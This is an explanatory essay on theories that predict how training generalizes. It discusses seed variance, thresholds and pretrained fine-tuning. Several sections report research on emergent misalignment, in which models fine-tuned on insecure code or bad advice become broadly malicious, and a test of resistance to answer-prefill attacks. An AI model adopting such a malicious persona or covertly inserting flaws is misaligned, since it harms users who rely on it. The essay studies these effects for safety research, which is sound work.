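The main alternative to a mathematical theory is the informal one in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to simulate many kinds of people and characters. In this theory, further training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would give the example's answer to its request, and expects training to make the Assistant more like that character.

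On this account, someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the user asked for flawed code, writing it is only helpful, so the broad misalignment should disappear, as it did. The account also fits stranger results, such as a model that learned outdated bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying that the United States had 38 states.

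In a forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that it could also have explained the opposite result. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly after training on such code would also have seemed to confirm the account. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance. A coauthor of the post replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and that no similar explanation would account for the opposite result with the bird names. The reader conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away, but did not concede the point about the code.

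This is difficult to settle by argument because the forecast depends on a small difference that nobody can judge by reading the code. Suppose a malicious author is 1% more likely than a careless one to write each of the 6,000 answers. If the examples count as independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of malice by 1.01⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶, which is enough to outweigh the large number of careless programmers in the world. If the careless author is 1% more likely to write each answer, the odds move just as far the other way. One could try to measure the difference by describing each author to a model without assistant training and recording the probability it gives to the answers. That would bring the account closer to an advance prediction, though fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating.

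Several experiments support parts of the account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations, present before fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data share. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment without fine-tuning. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on two narrow kinds of safety example made a model safer in other areas, and training on examples with a consequentialist outlook made its views more consequentialist. But some of the characters that training was meant to produce carried over to new situations much better than others. The account doesn't predict these differences or, as *Characterizing the Consistency of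 the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes, how coherent the new character will be.

Hunter and colleagues' measurements allow a broader test of the idea that training selects a character. If it does, traits that go together in people should also go together in models. They do to some extent, as the correlation of 0.32 in the table shows. Statistical analysis also found nearly the same three groups of related traits in all three models. One group combines narcissism, power-seeking and risk-taking. But the cooperative examples lowered agreeableness and care for the user, whereas human psychology suggests they would raise both.

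The training method also mattered. When Hunter and colleagues rewarded a model for showing a trait instead of training it on example answers, the spillover correlated at only 0.42 with the spillover from the examples. They conclude that the persona-selection account is roughly right about the direction of the changes but far from complete, because it does not explain why the method should matter. A defender of the account could reply that a rewarded model learns from its own answers rather than from the examples, and that different text may suggest different characters. Testing that reply would require specifying which characters the texts suggest before seeing the results.

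Li and colleagues reject the account more firmly. They found that a fine-tuned model's harmfulness depended on how close a question was to the training data, though an evil character ought to be evil everywhere. When they told a model in its prompt to be evil, its harmfulness didn't depend on this closeness. They also extracted a direction for misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Removing it from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. This seems to conflict with other results, in which removing shared directions prevented misalignment. But those directions came from a model before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues took theirs from models that had already been fine-tuned, so both results may hold.

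### Formats, lengths and checkpoints

The form of the training data can change the outcome considerably, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the substance the same. Across their models and datasets, such changes reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Zhang and colleagues did produce it with text written by people, using unpopular answers from a chemistry forum, but this text was already in question-and-answer form.

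In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment in a Qwen model was real, but that an apparently quick and lasting cure depended largely on the length of the training answers. They fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. The first round produced emergent misalignment. About 40 examples of good advice removed it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. This looked like a kind of immunity until the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With answers of similar length, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again.

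Forecasting is especially hard because the effect of fine-tuning can depend on how far the model's original training had progressed. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo 3, an open model, from many points in its original training and fine-tuned each copy on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as the original training went on. The results are averages over four random seeds, so chance in a single run is not an obvious explanation.

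Wen and colleagues saw similar reversals without fine-tuning. In one test, the prompt contained solved arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by a problem whose answer was not 4. A model can solve the last problem or continue the count. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 got 81% of such problems right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its training loss and scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout. A single further training step hardly changed its answers, and averaging the weights of copies saved at nearby points in training reduced the swings but did not remove them.

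Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits for general and shallow solutions compete for the network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which circuits prevail. They have no equation for this, but their tests were of some practical use. They picked one copy of the model that did well on the tests, saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training, and one that did badly, saved after 4.9 trillion. After the same further training, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on resistance to a common attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer.

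## Where do the theories break down?

Copies of OLMo 3 from different points in its original training responded differently to the same fine-tuning data. Networks can turn out differently even when they start from the same copy and see the same examples.

### One dataset, two rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On new examples like the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The worst models judged that a sentence implies any other sentence made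 from its words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the better and worse models lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape, which suggests two distinct solutions.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on fresh samples. They solved the case of a very large network with a fixed random first layer. Two such networks with different random draws of that layer have practically the same error on fresh samples. But a small constant shift of the inputs, chosen to hurt one network, roughly triples that network's error and barely affects the other's. In this case, theory correctly predicts that the random draw will matter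 and by how much.

Grammar provides the clearest example of two competing rules. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules disagree on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second gives correct English. Every network scored 100% on fresh samples. On sentences where the rules disagree, the networks that stabilized scored either 100% or 0%, and the others kept fluctuating between the rules.

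The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy, and these determined how likely it was to learn the correct rule. If none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn it. With some mixtures of statements, some seeds learned the correct rule and others didn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the task with 80 seeds and found that making the network larger did not remove this split. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds consistently followed the correct rule, but some consistently followed the first-verb rule.

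Larger models do look more predictable in which abilities they learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and at 410 million weights. The larger models also learned the task earlier on average. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) also reports that four seeds of a small language model developed the same large-scale internal structure, with some differences in detail. But an ability such as copying lowers the training loss, so training pushes every seed to acquire it eventually. When two rules fit the training data equally well, the training loss doesn't favor either, and nobody has shown that increasing model size makes different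 seeds learn the same one.

A theory can still forecast a probability for each rule, as with the plain learner that followed the first cue in 26% of random starts. Checking such a forecast takes many runs. If the true probability is 80%, the share among 80 networks will usually fall between 71% and 89%. A developer who trains one large model gets only one outcome, which can hardly confirm or refute an 80% forecast. The evidence would have to come from smaller networks, and the developer would need some reason to think that their probability also applies to the large model.

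### Forecasts near a threshold

Many of the theories predict an abrupt switch at a threshold, and the threshold often depends on constants that someone has to measure. In the free-energy example, solutions A and B have learning coefficients λ of 10 and 60, and the switch from A to B comes at about 54,500 examples. If a researcher estimates B's λ as 63, which is 5% too high, the predicted switch moves to about 58,100 examples.

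With 40,000 or 80,000 examples, the error of 3 in λ doesn't change which solution the researcher expects. With 56,000 examples, the forecast favours A by about 280 million to one, while the true odds favour B by about 620,000 to one, and the researcher can't tell from the calculation that the forecast is fragile. The error changes the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁴ because it is multiplied by ln 56,000, about 10.9, in the log odds.

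The forecast should account for the measurement error in λ. If the estimate of 63 has a standard error of 3, there is a 28% chance that the true λ is low enough for B to win at 56,000 examples. Forecasting that A will probably win, with a 28% chance for B, is much better than treating A as nearly certain. But this requires knowing how accurate the estimate is, and for large transformers nobody has true values of λ to compare it with.

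Real thresholds may also be more gradual than the equations imply. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40. As they made the networks wider, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of seeds with at least some success rose gradually. Where the share rises gradually, a small error in one of a theory's constants should change the predicted probability only slightly. But going from two layers to three changed the share of successful seeds abruptly.

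A network near a boundary may not settle on any rule. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the statements to be copied. With fewer than 5, networks memorized those structures, and with at least 50, they reliably adopted the general rule. With about 5 to 20, accuracy on the disputed sentences went up and down throughout training. The rule a network appeared to follow therefore depended on when training stopped, which a theory that predicts only the final solution can't account for.

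### What would a theory need to know about text?

Most of the exact results assume normally distributed inputs or inputs of ±1. Nobody has a comparable mathematical description of ordinary text, and an agent trained by reward changes its own data as it learns. Theorists hope for *universality*, meaning that most details of the data don't affect the result, so a simple model of the data gives the right answer for real data.

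Some good evidence supports this. The polynomial formula for kernels was derived for normally distributed data but also worked well on colour images. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) collects broader evidence. It is a manifesto by 14 researchers, several of whom developed the kernel theories described earlier. Images and sounds share certain statistical regularities, and word frequencies follow a similar law in many languages. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also become more alike as the models improve, although this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

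The polynomial formula did less well on some other kinds of data. In the experiments on in-context learning, whether a transformer memorized its tasks depended on the information that a normal approximation discards.

A theory that approximates the inputs as normally distributed can miss the difference between two classes. For example, let three inputs each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the label be their product. Within each class, every input averages zero and no two inputs are correlated. If a theory replaces each class with normally distributed inputs that have the same averages and correlations, the two classes become identical. The theory will then predict that no network can tell them apart, even though the product of the original inputs always gives the label.

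The same problem arises with text. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor" contain the same words equally often, so word frequencies can't explain why some BERT models told them apart and others did not. All 100 BERT models also had nearly the same accuracy on fresh samples, so universality in average performance doesn't imply that networks adopt the same rule.

Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They suggest that networks may learn from a small set of statistics. If researchers knew which statistics these were, they could check whether they distinguish between the rules in question, but no one has yet identified them for text.

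### From weights to goals

Simon and colleagues expect a theory they call "learning mechanics", which they compare to branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They say the emerging work mainly aims to describe "coarse aggregate statistics". They base their case on solvable models, limits in which networks become very large, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns shared across different networks. One practical success is a method that lets developers choose a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much larger one. The average loss of a language model also falls along a predictable curve as the model and its training data grow. But no theory can yet reliably calculate the steepness of that curve from the data and the architecture, and average loss is far easier to predict than which of two rules a network will adopt.

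Safety researchers want to know what a system is trying to do, but a theory of this kind describes weights, spectra and overlaps, none of which is labelled with a goal such as "get the coin". Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". The same problem arose in the 2022 forum post on the neural tangent kernel, which approached the subject from alignment research.

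Simon and colleagues reply that researchers can study networks at several levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and circuits inside trained networks, would be the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals would be the psychology. This division is reasonable, but it delays any prediction of which rule a network will adopt, because interpretability mostly examines networks after training. The mathematical definition of a "feature" is also still an open problem.

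They also answer several objections that they attribute to sceptics:

- *Decades of work have not produced a theory.* They reply that large networks are recent, experiments are cheap, and major sciences usually took decades.
- *Language models are far more complicated than anything theorists can solve.* They agree that reaching such models will take considerable time, and expect partial theories to be useful before then.
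- *The missing piece is a theory of data.* They think the field needs both.
- *AI will understand itself before people do.* They expect human experts to stay involved, and argue that people overseeing AI systems will want a theory they can read.

A partial theory can help engineers choose a better learning rate even if it doesn't address a network's goals, so its usefulness in engineering is weak evidence that it will eventually predict those goals.

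Stress tests offer a way around the vocabulary problem. D'Amour and colleagues recommend turning each requirement into such a test, a set of designed inputs paired with the expected behaviour. A theory that gives the network's output on every input, as the kernel formula does, could then predict the test result without any concept of a goal. For CoinRun, one would use the theory to calculate which way the agent runs in levels where the coin has been moved.

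Someone still has to choose the test inputs, and one well-chosen set is not enough, because knowing how well a model will do on one unfamiliar dataset would not help much in predicting how it will do on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families on at most 128 examples of sentence inference and tested each on seven other datasets. After controlling for accuracy on the original task, they found that higher accuracy on one unfamiliar dataset sometimes went with higher accuracy on another and sometimes with lower. For the same two datasets, the direction could change from model to model. One model with 30 billion weights scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, about chance, on another.

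### Starting from a trained network

Most solvable models start from random or tiny weights, but fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. Two papers from 2026 begin to cover this case, both using diagonal networks.

In Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, the network trains on one task and then on another. Before the second task, the researchers reset its output to zero but keep what the first layer has learned. They prove that fine-tuning then ends at the fit with the lowest total cost, where weight on an input is cheaper if that input has a larger value of

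s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p/c)²)) + γ².

Here p is the weight that pretraining gave to the input, c is the overall size of the starting weights before pretraining, and γ is the size of the output weights when fine-tuning begins. The number λ now measures the layers' relative starting sizes. It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative if the first layer started out smaller than the second.

Suppose pretraining taught the network to use cue a, with p = 1, and to ignore cue b. The fine-tuning examples are (1, 2) with the label +1 and (−1, −2) with the label −1, so the cues always agree and b is twice as large. The cost formula then gives final weights of (s/2)·sinh(ν) for a and (s/2)·sinh(2ν) for b, each with its own s, where ν takes the value that fits the labels. With c = 0.01, the network's output on the conflict input (1, −2) is:

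| Pretraining | λ | γ | Output on (1, −2) | Cue followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used neither cue | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | b |
| used cue a | 0 | 0 | +0.81 | a |
| used cue a | −0.99 | 0 | −0.40 | b |
| used cue a | 0 | 3 | −0.53 | b |

Pretraining can reverse the choice. But the networks in the second and third rows gave identical answers to every input after pretraining, because λ doesn't affect the function that pretraining learns, only how that function is divided between the two layers. After identical fine-tuning, they follow different cues. Even thorough testing of a pretrained model's behaviour is therefore not always enough to predict how fine-tuning will change it.

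Anguita and colleagues also prove that a network can't rely fully on inherited features while fully favouring solutions that use few inputs. They tested the practical side of the theory on a ResNet-18, which they pretrained on 98 classes of photographs and fine-tuned on two others, with 50 random choices of the two. Starting the earlier layers with smaller weights improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests, although the settings did not always rank in the expected order. The test measured accuracy on fresh samples, so it doesn't show which cues the networks relied on.

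*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes networks that keep the pretrained output instead of resetting it, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. When the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, the penalty for using a new input is proportional to the size of its weight, but there is no penalty for using an inherited input, however large its weight, as long as the weight keeps its sign. Reversing the sign incurs twice the usual penalty.

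This can save a lot of data. If s of d inputs matter and pretraining has found all but m of them, with the right signs, the network needs on the order of s + m·ln(d) noiseless examples. If 50 of 10,000 inputs matter and pretraining has missed 5 of them, this comes to about 96, compared with about 265 for the usual s·ln(d/s) without pretraining, ignoring constant factors. The same preference can also preserve old mistakes. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with noisy data and a suitable stopping point, the network finds every input that matters but may keep using irrelevant inputs it inherited.

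Both theories concern weighted sums of normally distributed inputs, a setting very different from a language model. They also describe smooth training, with no randomness from the order of the examples, though in practice that order can determine the outcome. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports fine-tuning image models from fixed pretrained weights to judge whether two shapes are the same. Only the order of the training examples varied between the five runs. In the two set-ups that generalized best, most runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, while one or two did much worse on all of them.
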